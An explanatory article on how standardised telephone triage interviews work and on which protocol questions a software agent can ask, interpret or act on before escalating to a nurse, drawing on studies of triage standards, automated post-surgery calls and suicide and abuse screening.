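# Automating standardised triage interviews: which questions an agent can ask and when to escalate to a human nurse

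## How a standardised triage interview works

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from which service. In remote triage, someone makes that decision by telephone or text before a clinician has seen the patient. Nurse lines, urgent-care services and clinics do this by interview. The caller, either the patient or someone speaking for them, answers questions written in advance, and the answers lead to a disposition, which may be an ambulance, the emergency department now, an appointment today or care at home. Software agents now conduct part of this interview. Most of them run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language. How much of the work an agent can take over, and when it has to bring in a nurse, depends first on how the interview is structured.

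A nurse can choose a disposition without making a diagnosis. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, describe triage as ranking requests by urgency, and note that for first-contact services, sending the patient to the right place often matters more than naming the condition. Nurses who follow Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026), the manual for a large American set of questions, do not diagnose over the phone. For example, a nurse can send a man with chest pain to hospital because the cause could be his heart, without knowing whether it is.

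Telephone triage is hard to do well from memory because the nurse cannot see the patient and must direct each caller to the lowest adequate level of care without missing anyone who is seriously ill. *Development and testing of the KERNset*, a Dutch study of how to rate triage calls, reports that in earlier research about 10% of contacts were potentially unsafe on average, rising to 50% where researchers used simulated high-risk patients. A protocol is the written set of questions for one complaint, with the level of care that each answer leads to. It guards against the simplest cause of error, which is forgetting a question. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content gives other reasons to use protocols: callers get consistent advice, doctors can safely delegate calls, and supervisors have a standard for checking nurses' work. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of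 call handling*, did this kind of check at 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, using undercover test callers to measure what share of the obligatory questions staff asked.

### The order of a call

A routine call opens with the patient's name, age, sex and location, and a telephone number so the nurse can ring back if the line drops. In TriageConnect's *Scripts*, from a Dutch training site, the nurse asks for the postcode and house number where the patient is now, in case an ambulance has to go there. The nurse then checks that the patient really is at that address, since the caller may be in another city. If a call sounds like an emergency, Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content says the first available nurse should take it and finish triage and first aid before collecting personal details.

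The next step is to check for immediate threats to life. Dutch nurses must check airway, breathing, circulation and disability (roughly, whether the brain and nerves are working) and send an ambulance at once if they find a direct threat, according to *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*. English call handlers ask about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, and about a few conditions that callers tend to identify correctly, such as heart attack and stroke, according to NHS Pathways' *How it works*. The Schmitt-Thompson call sequence has no separate step for this. Its life-threat questions are at the start of each protocol, so the nurse must recognise an emergency unaided before opening one. The publisher suggests reading the ambulance section of every protocol as practice.

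Then the nurse asks an open question about the main complaint, aiming to identify the most serious symptom within a minute. How the symptom began matters as much as what it is. In the Schmitt-Thompson set, sudden numbness on one side of the body that is still present calls for an ambulance, while weakness on one side that came on over days calls for an immediate visit to the doctor's office, which is three urgency levels lower. The nurse keeps the medical history brief, asking only about what might change the outcome.

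The nurse chooses a protocol based on the caller's complaint. Schmitt-Thompson's office-hours set has 268 protocols for adults, most of them named after a symptom, and the nurse finds the right one with a search word. If the caller has several symptoms, the nurse picks the most serious. Between 5 and 10% of calls need two protocols, usually because the symptoms come from unrelated parts of the body, and the caller then gets the more urgent of the two results. Some protocols redirect the nurse to another one. For example, a nurse who has opened the protocol for widespread rash and hears a description of hives moves to the hives protocol. Choosing the wrong protocol is hard to recover from, because the caller can answer its questions accurately and still get the wrong disposition.

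The nurse then asks the protocol's own questions, which run from most to least urgent and end in a disposition, and gives advice. A patient going to hospital gets little advice beyond first aid. A patient staying at home gets two or three instructions and repeats them back in their own words. The nurse also tells them to call again if they get worse or if specific changes occur, such as a fever that lasts more than three days. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content treats a second call about the same problem within 12 hours as a cause for concern, and a third call as a reason to see the patient.

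### The first "yes" decides

A protocol groups its questions by disposition, with the most urgent group first. The nurse works down the list and stops at the first "yes", which determines the disposition. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), who built software that applies the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, formalise this rule by numbering the groups from 1 (most urgent) to *m* (least urgent) and choosing the disposition of the lowest-numbered group that contains any positive answer.

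Within a group, the nurse may ask the questions in any order and skip any that the caller has already answered. The nurse must know the answer to every question in one group before moving down to the next. A question that the caller has not clearly answered counts as unknown, not as a "no", and the nurse cannot move down until it is answered.

This rule does not combine answers, so two findings that each call for an appointment today still produce an appointment today. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content lets the nurse choose a more urgent disposition for a patient with several moderately serious symptoms, a complicated history or a long journey to care. A patient who sounds very sick or weak should come in immediately, even if every answer was "no". The publisher discourages nurses from choosing a less urgent disposition, partly because of the legal consequences.

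The rule also means that a single "yes" is enough to send an ambulance, whereas care at home normally requires a "no" to every more urgent question. The mildest cases therefore take the most questions and depend on the most answers being right. A false "no" to one of the first questions can leave a dying patient at home, while one near the end might delay an appointment by a day.

### A worked example: vomiting in an adult

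The protocol below is invented for illustration and is not for clinical use. Its second question is modelled on a real Schmitt-Thompson question that Janiszewski and colleagues quote. A real protocol would have many more questions.

| Group | Question | Disposition if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the patient hard to wake, or has the patient fainted? | Ambulance |
| 2 | Does the vomit contain blood, or dark material like coffee grounds? *Exception: a few red streaks, once only* | Emergency department now |
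| 3 | Has the patient gone 12 hours without passing urine? | Seen today |
| 4 | Has the vomiting lasted more than 48 hours? | Seen within a day |
| – | "No" to all of the above | Care at home |

For example, a man has been vomiting for three days. He is alert and has not fainted, he has seen no blood, and he passed urine this morning. The answers to groups 1 to 3 are all "no" and the answer to group 4 is "yes", so he should see someone within a day. If he had last passed urine 14 hours ago, the answer to group 3 would be "yes", he would need to be seen today, and the nurse would have no reason to ask about the 48 hours.

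The second question takes more care because it covers two appearances of blood and has an exception. Blood that has sat in the stomach turns dark and grainy, so either fresh-looking or dark, grainy blood counts as a "yes". Under the exception, if the man noticed a few red streaks on one occasion, the answer counts as "no" and the nurse carries on to group 3. If the streaks came back the next time he vomited, the exception no longer applies, and he goes to the emergency department. If a caller says only "a bit of blood", the nurse still has to find out how much and how often.

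Or suppose that his wife is calling, and she flushed the toilet without looking, so group 2 is unknown. She may be able to tell the nurse that he has passed no urine since last night, which would settle group 3, but the nurse cannot safely stop at "seen today" while the question about blood is unanswered. The nurse would next ask the man himself. If that fails, the general advice from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content is to see the patient when in doubt.

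### Who asks the questions

In most countries, a nurse conducts the triage interview. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content writes its protocols for nurses, mainly registered nurses with extra training. In its *Gold-Standard Nurse Telehealth Triage Guidelines*, the company claims 95% of the medical call centres in North America as customers.

Nurses also ask the questions in the Netherlands, under the supervision of a general practitioner. Out-of-hours services there have used the Netherlands Triage Standard since 2011. According to *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, the nurse chooses one of 56 main complaints and enters the answers to about five questions, and the software then generates an urgency level. *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* gives the deadlines: an ambulance within 15 minutes at U1, a general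 practitioner within one hour at U2, three hours at U3 and 24 hours at U4, and telephone advice at U5. The most urgent level, U0, is for patients who need resuscitation. Nurses can overrule the result. Gottwald, de Bont and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children*, found overruled scores in 7.8% of 22,089 consultations from 2015 and 2016.

Germany's out-of-hours number, 116117, has used a program called SmED, which its makers adapted from a Swiss system. Its users can be nurses, practice assistants or paramedics. They first exclude an immediate threat to life, and the program then proposes an urgency and a place of care, which they discuss with the patient. Hansen, Menzel and colleagues (2025), in *Association between patient characteristics and recommendations by medical on-call service 116117*, say the whole assessment takes about two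 and a half minutes. Sources disagree on how the software works. Hansen and colleagues write that it uses neural networks, but *Implementation of a Standardized Initial Assessment for Demand Management* describes well-defined questions and an algorithm built on red flags, which are symptoms or facts that by themselves call for urgent assessment. The difference would affect how easily someone could trace a recommendation back to a particular answer.

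England is the exception in having health advisors without clinical training ask the questions on its NHS 111 line, which runs on NHS Pathways. They should receive ten weeks of training for the role, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* reports over 15 million calls a year across NHS 111, its online version and half of England's ambulance services.

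After the life-threat questions, the advisor picks the affected area on a body map and follows the caller's worst symptom. Each answer determines the next question, but the interview still runs from grave to mild. If the caller has no single worst symptom, the advisor should seek clinical advice. Only clinicians can open a further module, which is for complex calls and for checking earlier assessments. About half of all callers go on to secondary triage, a second assessment by a clinician. This system is the most interesting of the four for work on agents because it already separates asking the questions from exercising clinical judgement.

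### What a caller cannot measure

Staff who triage patients on arrival at an emergency department use different instruments, such as the Emergency Severity Index, a common five-level scale. Nurses who apply it see the patient in person and can measure vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Janiszewski and colleagues left cases derived from the index's handbook out of their telephone tests because the correct urgency level depended partly on bedside measurements that a caller could not report.

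Telephone protocols rely on signs that a layperson can notice. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content grades breathing difficulty partly by whether the patient can speak in whole sentences (mild), phrases (moderate) or only single words (severe). A nurse may ask a parent to count a child's breaths or hold the child near the phone, but the publisher warns that callers vary in how accurately they can take vital signs. The vomiting protocol above uses 12 hours without urine as a rough sign of dehydration that needs no equipment. Telephone triage is still related to in-person triage, since the Dutch telephone standard derives partly from the Manchester Triage System, which relies on physical assessment.

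### Counting the errors

Triage errors are either under-triage, which assigns a less urgent disposition than the patient needs, or over-triage, which assigns a more urgent one. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 1,000 calls and reviewers later establish who needed urgent care.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent disposition | 90 | 180 | 270 |
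| Less urgent disposition | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 10 are under-triage and the 180 are over-triage. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent care whom the service identified (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of patients not needing urgent care whom the service left at a lower level (720 of 900, or 80%). Positive predictive value, calculated from the top row, is the share of patients flagged as urgent who needed urgent care (90 of 270, or 33%). It depends heavily on the proportion of callers who need urgent care. If only 20 of the 1,000 callers had needed it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 correct flags out of 214, or about 8%.

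On a scale with more than two levels, under-triage and over-triage rates can differ from the error rates implied by sensitivity and specificity. *Aspects of triage for infants* reports a test in which 116 triage staff used the Dutch standard on 40 fictional child cases. Under-triage was 17.4% and over-triage 20.2%, while sensitivity for high urgency was 85% and specificity 90%. The under-triage and over-triage figures are shares of all assessments and include any departure from the expert panel's level, even U5 in place of U4, so the 17.4% is not the share of emergencies missed. Sensitivity and specificity reflect only errors that cross the line between U2 and U3.

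Researchers also need an observable definition of "needed urgent care". One option is to use the judgement of an expert panel. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, instead counted who attended an emergency department or was admitted to hospital within 24 hours. This records what happened to real patients, but people tend to go to an emergency department when a nurse has just told them to, so attendance partly measures the advice itself.

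## Which questions an agent can ask, and which need a nurse

Each question in a protocol involves three jobs: asking it, interpreting the reply as "yes", "no" or unknown, and acting on the result by moving to the next question, choosing a disposition or sending an ambulance. A nurse does all three in a few seconds and has little reason to think of them separately, but software can do one well and another badly. An agent can read out "Does the vomit contain blood?" as clearly as any nurse. Deciding whether "a bit, maybe" means "yes" is harder, and acting on that decision, for example by leaving a patient at home overnight, carries its own risks.

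England's NHS 111 already divides the work among people in roughly this way. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system with a similar division of work. g-AMIE takes a patient's history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or a recommendation. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and removes any advice. After the conversation, a doctor reads the transcript and a draft note, corrects the note, and either approves a message to the patient or arranges a follow-up consultation. The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients.

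A caller with crushing chest pain can't wait for a doctor to read the notes later, so a triage agent needs faster ways out of the interview. It can escalate, which means handing the interview or the decision to a nurse, or it can use an emergency exit, which sends the caller straight to an ambulance or emergency service. The software acts alone in an emergency exit, and this is easy to defend because waiting for a nurse would be worse than a false alarm.

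### Five tests for a question

The first consideration for any question is whether the caller can answer it without an examination. A caller can say whether she has vomited, but neither she nor a nurse on the telephone can tell whether there are inflammatory cells inside her eye. If the caller can't know the answer, it makes little difference whether an agent or a nurse asks, and the patient needs to be examined in person.

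It also matters whether the answer is closed, meaning it must be yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a short list. An agent can check whether a reply is one of the allowed answers and ask again if it isn't, but it can't check an open answer this way.

Some wrong answers are easy to detect. A body temperature of 102 can only be in Fahrenheit, and a postcode that does not exist will fail a lookup. But a false "no" to a question about chest pain looks the same as a true one, so nobody notices the error until the patient gets worse.

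Wrong answers also differ in the harm they do, because a false "no" early in the interview can lead to a death, while a false "yes" usually leads to an unnecessary visit.

The last test is whether the answer requires an immediate response from a person. If a caller reports heavy bleeding, software can tell them to get an ambulance. A caller who says he intends to kill himself tonight needs a person to talk to while help is on its way.

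Roughly speaking, a question is worth asking by telephone only if the caller knows enough to answer it. An agent can safely interpret the answer when it is closed and errors are easy to see. Serious potential harm and the need for a human response are reasons to leave the action to a nurse. The table applies all five tests. Its last column is a judgement, and a cautious service could reasonably leave more to the nurse.

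| Question | Can the caller know? | Closed answer? | Would an error show? | Harm if wrong | Human needed at once? | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | Usually | Yes | Often, when read back | Very high if an ambulance is needed | No | Agent does all three jobs |
| Age, pregnancy, medicines, past illness | Mostly, less so for another person | Partly | Sometimes, against the record | Moderate to high | No | Agent asks; nurse interprets unclear medicines or a possible pregnancy |
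| Onset and duration | Usually | Duration yes, suddenness no | Sometimes | High for sudden symptoms | No | Agent asks and works out the hours; nurse interprets a vague onset |
| Yes-or-no red flags | Usually | Yes | Rarely, for a false "no" | Very high | Sometimes, after the ambulance | Agent asks and acts on a clear "yes"; nurse takes unclear replies |
| Severity | Only by the patient's own standard | In form only | Rarely | High | Sometimes | Agent asks what the patient can still do; nurse interprets |
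| Home measurements | With a working device | Yes | Often, if implausible | Moderate to high | Rarely | Agent asks and checks units; nurse interprets surprising values |
| Observations of the patient | Uncertain | In form only | Rarely | Very high | Often | Agent asks and acts on a clear danger sign; otherwise nurse listens |
| Rashes and wounds | Appearance, but not meaning | No | Rarely | Usually moderate | Rarely | Agent collects the description; nurse interprets |
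| What worries the caller | Yes | No | Rarely | Varies | Sometimes | Agent asks and keeps the exact words; nurse reads them |
| Suicide, violence, abuse | Yes, but may hide it | In form only | Rarely | Very high | Yes | Agent may ask; nurse takes over on a "yes" or a hesitation |

### Names, histories and times

Identity and location are the easiest questions to automate. Dora, an automated telephone system for patients who have had eye surgery, already confirms who has answered before it asks about symptoms. For triage, the location matters more than the name, and a caller may give an address that is real but wrong, such as the patient's home when she has fallen ill at her sister's. The agent can catch this mistake by asking "Is the patient there now?", but not by reading the address back.

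An agent can easily ask a caller's age. Pregnancy is harder, because "no" can mean "not as far as I know", which a protocol should treat as unknown if the caller has abdominal pain. Medicines are harder still, because the protocol may need to know whether the patient takes a blood thinner, and people remember their drugs as "the little white one" or "something for my heart". An agent connected to the patient's record can compare it with the caller's answer, but records also have gaps. In *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, a study of Dora at two English hospital trusts, Higham, Sideri and colleagues found that the notes did not consistently list risk factors such as one common form of macular degeneration. A match between the caller's answer and the record is therefore only mildly reassuring, and a mismatch is a reason to ask again.

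An agent can establish duration better than a tired human can. If a caller says that her husband last passed urine "before bed", the agent can ask what time that was and work out whether 12 hours have passed. Suddenness is harder to measure. "It came on quickly" may mean within seconds or over a weekend, and for one-sided numbness that difference changes the disposition. The agent can offer choices ("within a minute, within an hour, or over days?"), but if the caller cannot choose, a nurse should hear the caller's account.

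### What automated calls after surgery have shown

Yes-or-no questions about red flags are the core of any protocol. The most useful evidence on how software handles them comes from Dora, a program made by the British company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients after routine cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view).

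*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software, Dora, interprets a reply. A classifier matches the patient's words to one of a fixed set of meanings, such as "red eye", and gives the match a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase, up to twice. Fixed rules then turn the five results into "no clinical concerns" or "potential clinical concerns". If any symptom remains unclear, or the patient asks something Dora cannot answer, the result is "potential clinical concerns". A telephone protocol requires the same treatment of unknown answers.

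Researchers have measured Dora against several standards. In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert and colleagues, 2024), an ophthalmologist supervised the calls live. Wanten and colleagues had a clinician judge recordings of Dutch calls, and also compared Dora's results with the clinic's own telephone consultations. Hatamnejad and colleagues compared calls in Ontario with an optometrist's examination.

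| Study | Dora compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meinert and colleagues, 202 patients | An ophthalmologist supervising the same call | 94% | 86% |
| Wanten and colleagues, 100 patients, week 1 | A clinician hearing a recording of the same call | 100% | 79% |
| Wanten and colleagues, 87 patients, week 1 | A separate telephone call by a clinician | 100% | 42% |
| Hatamnejad and colleagues, 161 completed calls | An optometrist's examination | 96% | 77% |

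These rows measure different things. A clinician who hears the same call checks how the agent interpreted the answers, whereas an examination also shows whether the questions could have found the problem. In the study by Meinert and colleagues, Dora would have discharged 117 patients. Of these, 11 later needed an unexpected change in their care, and the supervising ophthalmologist would have discharged all 11 as well. Wanten and colleagues found four such patients among the 98 who had a call at four weeks. Three had no symptoms, and their inflammation was visible only through a slit lamp, the microscope that eye doctors use, so a nurse reading out the same questions would probably have missed them too. The fourth had double vision, which came from the other eye.

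The 100% in the third row is weak evidence because it rests on a single patient about whom the clinician had concerns. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 100%. In the same comparison, Dora flagged 51 of the 87 patients, so 50 would have had a follow-up call that the clinic's staff thought unnecessary.

In the Dutch study, two patients reported new floaters, but Dora failed to capture their replies and asked again. Both then said "no", and the software recorded that answer. Perhaps the patients took the repeated question as a sign that they had misunderstood it. Any agent that repeats questions should treat a "yes" followed by a "no" as unknown and pass it to a person.

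Higham and colleagues, some of whom work for Ufonia, followed Dora in routine use. Of 1,213 patients who completed a call three weeks after surgery, Dora found no concerns in 767 (63%). Within two weeks, four of those 767 needed an unexpected change in their care and the other 99.5% (the negative predictive value) did not. Of the 446 patients Dora flagged, 75 (16.8%) had a real problem. On these figures, clearing all 1,213 patients without a call would have been correct for about 93% of them. Most of the patients Dora cleared had no examination afterwards, so the count of four depends on patients with problems coming back.

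A human quality reviewer at Ufonia made one of the four errors. The patient had given only reassuring answers to the fixed questions, saying that the eye was white and painless and that vision was good, but then asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call, and the reviewer changed the result to "no concerns". The patient turned out to have a fragment of lens left in the eye. The useful clue had come from the patient's own question.

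Studies of other operations provide more evidence about reaching patients than about accuracy. *Association of Automated Text Messaging With Patient Response Rate After Same-Day Surgery* (2021) reports that 85.3% of patients answered automated texts, while telephone calls reached 49.2%. The higher response rate did not come with a higher rate of detected complications. Telephone calls found 199 complications among 5,706 patients (3.5%), and texts led to a call about complications for 255 of 8,404 patients (3.0%). The telephone count excluded cataract patients, so the two groups may have had different operations, but the figures are a reason not to treat a high response rate as a safety result.

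According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, the next version of Dora will use a large language model to hold the conversation in several languages. A fixed algorithm will still classify the result, and a clinician will review it. Allowing flexibility in the conversation but not in the classification seems sensible. However, the accuracy figures above come from a scripted system, so they may not apply to the new version.

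### Severity, measurements and signs

Callers use a 0-to-10 pain scale differently, so one person's 4 is another's 8, even though "How bad is the pain?" looks like a closed question when answered with a number. After same-day surgery, the hospital that sent the automated texts counted any pain score above 3 as a complication. That rule is workable for people recovering from known operations when a nurse will ring back, but it would be a poor way to tell indigestion from a heart attack. An agent learns more by asking how the pain affects the patient, such as whether she can walk across the room or whether it woke her, because two callers are more likely to mean the same thing by their answers. A nurse can also hear when a caller says "it's not too bad" through gritted teeth. The Dora studies did not test whether software can weigh a caller's tone of voice against the words.

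The Dutch study shows that a sample of routine patients reveals little about severity. Dora and the clinician who heard the recordings agreed about pain in 97% of calls at one week, but the kappa statistic, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Almost no patients had significant pain, so the two would have agreed on most calls by chance.

An agent can ask for a thermometer or glucose meter reading because the answer is a number. It can reject impossible values and ask which unit the device displays. A glucose reading of 20 is very high in the units that British meters use and dangerously low in American ones. The agent cannot see whether the thermometer was under a child's arm for only three seconds, or whether the test strips are out of date, so Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's caution about how well callers take vital signs applies equally to software.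 A worrying reading should raise the urgency, but a normal one should not cancel a worrying symptom. If the caller has no thermometer, the agent should record the temperature as unknown.

Some questions ask the caller to examine the patient, such as "Are his lips blue?" or "Can she finish a sentence?" The caller may never have seen blue lips, may be standing in poor light, or may be too frightened to look carefully. Colour changes are also harder to see on dark skin. If the caller gives a definite "yes, they're blue", the agent should use the emergency exit at once. A "no" is much less reliable. For breathing, a nurse can ask to speak to the patient and listen for herself, so she relies less on the caller's judgement. A text agent cannot hear the patient. A voice agent receives the sound, but transcribing speech into text loses most of the information about breathing, and a service would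 need to test whether the software recognises breathlessness before relying on it.

### Skin, wounds and the caller's own words

Callers often lack the words to describe a rash they can see. The protocol may depend on whether spots fade under pressure or whether patches are raised and itchy, but a caller might say only "it's all red". An agent can ask about the rash's site, size, spread and timing. It should be more cautious about naming the rash, because a wrong name can lead to the wrong protocol.

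Wounds raise a similar difficulty. *Digital Follow-Up After Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) reports that telephone follow-up after gallbladder removal found more wound infections than an automated survey did. The researchers suggest that the survey missed subtler signs. They add that many of the infections found by telephone needed only advice on wound care, so the survey may have missed less of clinical importance than the difference in counts suggests. A patient contacting a nurse line with a spreading infection might tick only "a little red", and a protocol can partly guard against this by asking separately about fever, spread and feeling generally ill. *Satisfactory Evaluation of Call Service Using AI After Ureteral Stent Insertion* (2025) describes scripted calls that used this approach with patients who had had a tube placed between kidney and bladder. The calls asked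 directly about fever, severe pain and blood in the urine, and told patients with high fever to return to hospital.

Large language models let software ask open questions such as "What is worrying you most?", whereas older systems needed replies that matched a menu. Vedadi and colleagues found that g-AMIE took better histories than doctors and nurse practitioners working under the same restriction, though only in text conversations with patient actors. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) found that under-triage fell by 79.7% when they gave GPT-5.2 a nurse–patient dialogue as well as vital signs. However, another model had written those dialogues from instructions that included the correct urgency level and described how a patient at that level behaves, so GPT-5.2 may have inferred the level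 from cues in the dialogue.

The lens fragment case, though small, is better evidence for leaving room for the caller's own words. It also suggests that an agent can use those words by asking the open question, searching the reply for symptoms that belong in the protocol, and passing the exact wording to the nurse. A summary such as "patient concerned about eye" would have left out the sensitivity to light.

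### Suicide

Suicide questions look easy to automate because the best-known set, the Columbia screener, has six questions with simple branching. The wording below is condensed from the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (2026) and from *C SSRS* (2023), a Texas copy of the form.

| Question | What the interviewer asks about | Next step |
|---|---|---|
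| 1 | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Ask 2 |
| 2 | Actual thoughts of killing oneself | "Yes": ask 3 to 6. "No": go to 6 |
| 3 | Thinking about how to do it | Ask 4 |
| 4 | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | Ask 5 |
| 5 | Working out the details, and intending to carry them out | Ask 6 |
| 6 | Anything done or prepared to end one's life, ever and in the past three months | End |

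The Texas form marks questions 4 and 5 as high risk. Otherwise, the answers do not determine the disposition. In *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, the Columbia Lighthouse Project tells each organisation to set its own criteria for what happens next, taking account of how recent the thoughts or acts were. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a systematic review, reports that most studies count any recent suicidal thought or any attempt as positive, but one left out the wish to be dead. The review also found mixed evidence on the scale's measurement properties.

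Software has been able to ask these questions for more than a decade. In an automated telephone version of the Columbia scale, patients answer by pressing keys. Much of the research on it comes from people with a financial stake in it. For example, Gwaltney, Mundt and colleagues (2017) studied whether telephone and tablet versions are equivalent. The company ERT funded their work, and two of them held shares in a firm that earns royalties from the scale.

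Interpreting a spoken answer is harder than counting key presses. Suppose a man says he has thought about an overdose but would never go through with it. The Columbia Lighthouse Project gives a nearly identical example of a "yes" to question 3, and his words suggest a "no" to question 4. A nurse who heard him pause before "never" would probably ask again. Question 5 covers both a plan and the intention to carry it out, so the agent can't tell from a single "yes" which he has confirmed.

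People may well be more candid with a machine. *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*, a scoping review, describes a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which patients seemed willing to tell a computer things they might not tell a clinician. The computer also appeared to predict suicidality better than the clinician's interview. Another review, *Information and Communication Technology Use in Suicide Prevention*, reports that web questionnaires seemed in some cases to make disclosure easier than face-to-face assessment did.

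The findings on chatbots are more mixed. *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* cites some studies in which chatbots reduced socially desirable answers, which people give to look better, and others in which chatbots increased them. Chatbots that talked fluently or looked more human tended to draw more of these answers on sensitive subjects. If the same is true of voices, making an agent warmer and more lifelike could reduce the candour that was one reason for using it. The advantage is plausible but not established, because a computer terminal in 1989 is very different from a fluent voice on the telephone.

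The larger problem is what happens after a "yes", which Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation in a Generative AI*. Participants used Sona, a mental-health chatbot. The app first gave them a standard depression questionnaire, which the chatbot did not word or score. One item asked how often in the past two weeks they had thought they would be better off dead or had thought of hurting themselves. Any answer to this item above "not at all" alerted a team of clinicians, who then telephoned the participant.

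In the first phase, 81 of 624 people (13%) gave such an answer. The clinicians began calling after 11.2 minutes on average and reached 25 of the 81 (31%). In the second phase, they added text messages, and what people said to the chatbot could also trigger alerts. They reached 73 of 172 (42%).

Most of the people the clinicians reached were not in immediate danger. Of 71 completed assessments in the second phase, 30 were negative and 40 showed some risk without current thoughts of suicide. One person had current thoughts of suicide and a concrete plan. That person had set off an alert a month earlier, but the clinicians could not reach them by telephone, email or text. After the second alert, the person did not pick up the telephone but did answer texts. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service to check on the person, and police made the visit.

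These were volunteers recruited online for research on a wellness app, none of whom had rung for help. Callers to a nurse line should be easier to reach, and easiest while they are still on the call. It would therefore be better for the agent to keep them talking until a nurse joins the conversation than to promise to ring back in 11 minutes. The study offers some support for this, since 48 of the 56 people whom the clinicians never reached in the first phase later talked to the chatbot again, though Glasner and colleagues point out that this does not mean they were safe.

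The next tasks need a person because they are hard to write down as questions. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), when a young person discloses suicidal thoughts, clinicians assess how severe and imminent the danger is, connect those at high risk with emergency services, and encourage contact with a parent or another trusted adult. They may also draw up a safety plan, which includes limiting access to the means of suicide. Much of this is negotiation. The one participant with a suicide plan refused a safety plan, and the clinician had to decide whether to send someone to the participant's home anyway.

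*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots working alone roughly matched experts on very low and very high risk but could not separate the levels in between. None of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Many of the models in that review are now old. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on written questions from older people and their carers. On the 30 high-risk questions, ChatGPT under-triaged 16.7%, Gemini 26.7% and Doubao 36.7%, and the models had trouble with indirect signals. For example, an older man may say that he has put his affairs in order without answering "yes" to any question on the Columbia form.

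Glasner and colleagues report much better figures for the program that read Sona's transcripts. It raised an alert for all 58 test dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and for only 2 of 309 without warning signs. The test left out the ambiguous dialogues, where the other studies found the failures. The program also read each transcript after the conversation had ended, when a telephone caller would already have hung up.

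In the same study, the team scheduled the questionnaire for hours when clinicians were on duty. Only 1.3% of the questionnaire's alerts came at the weekend, outside those hours, compared with 16% of the alerts from conversation. Callers can bring up suicide at any time, even if a service schedules its own questions about it, so an agent that answers at night must be able to reach a person at night.

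### Violence and abuse

When an agent asks about abuse, the abuser may be in the room, or may even be the caller, answering for the patient. This difficulty is mostly absent from the suicide studies. If a woman on speakerphone answers "no" to "Has anyone hurt you?", her answer gives the agent very little information, and the question may have put her in more danger.

Before asking a patient about abuse, the agent should find out whether she can talk freely, using a question that would sound ordinary to anyone listening. She can answer "Is now a good time for some private questions?" with a plain "no". If she is not alone, or if someone else is answering for her, the agent should skip the questions about abuse, record the answers as unknown and tell the nurse, who can ask to speak to her alone or arrange for someone to see her. An unexplained injury, or a second voice correcting her answers,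 is a reason to bring in the nurse even if she has denied any abuse.

Typing is quieter than speaking, which favours text, but messages stay on a phone that a partner may check. After a suicide alert, Sona's team emailed a list of resources to people who did not answer and sometimes rang their emergency contacts. Both steps could be dangerous for a woman whose emergency contact is the man who hits her. A nurse can ask what is safe to send and whom to call. The research on candour with computers concerns suicide and mental health, mostly with people answering for themselves, and its findings may not hold when a partner is listening.

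Threats against other people need the same handover to a nurse as suicidal thoughts. Sona's transcript program raised one type of alert for both suicidal thoughts and imminent harm to others, and a clinician did the assessment that followed. A single alert makes sense for calling in a nurse, but when someone else is at risk, the nurse may need the police more than a safety plan.

### How strong is the case for automated asking?

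The argument for letting an agent ask the questions is fairly strong. Software that follows a fixed list does not forget a question. An agent can ring in the evening and at weekends, and try a second number if nobody answers the first. Most patients tolerate it well. In the study by Higham and colleagues, people with a median age of 77 gave a median score of 9 out of 10 for recommending Dora. Meinert and colleagues estimated a saving of £35.18 in staff costs per patient.

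An over-cautious agent can move work around without removing much of it. In routine use, Dora flagged 371 people who turned out to have no problem, and each flag meant a call from a clinician within 48 hours. That is tolerable when Dora replaces 1,213 calls. But people ring a nurse line because something is wrong, so an agent there could flag a far larger share of callers.

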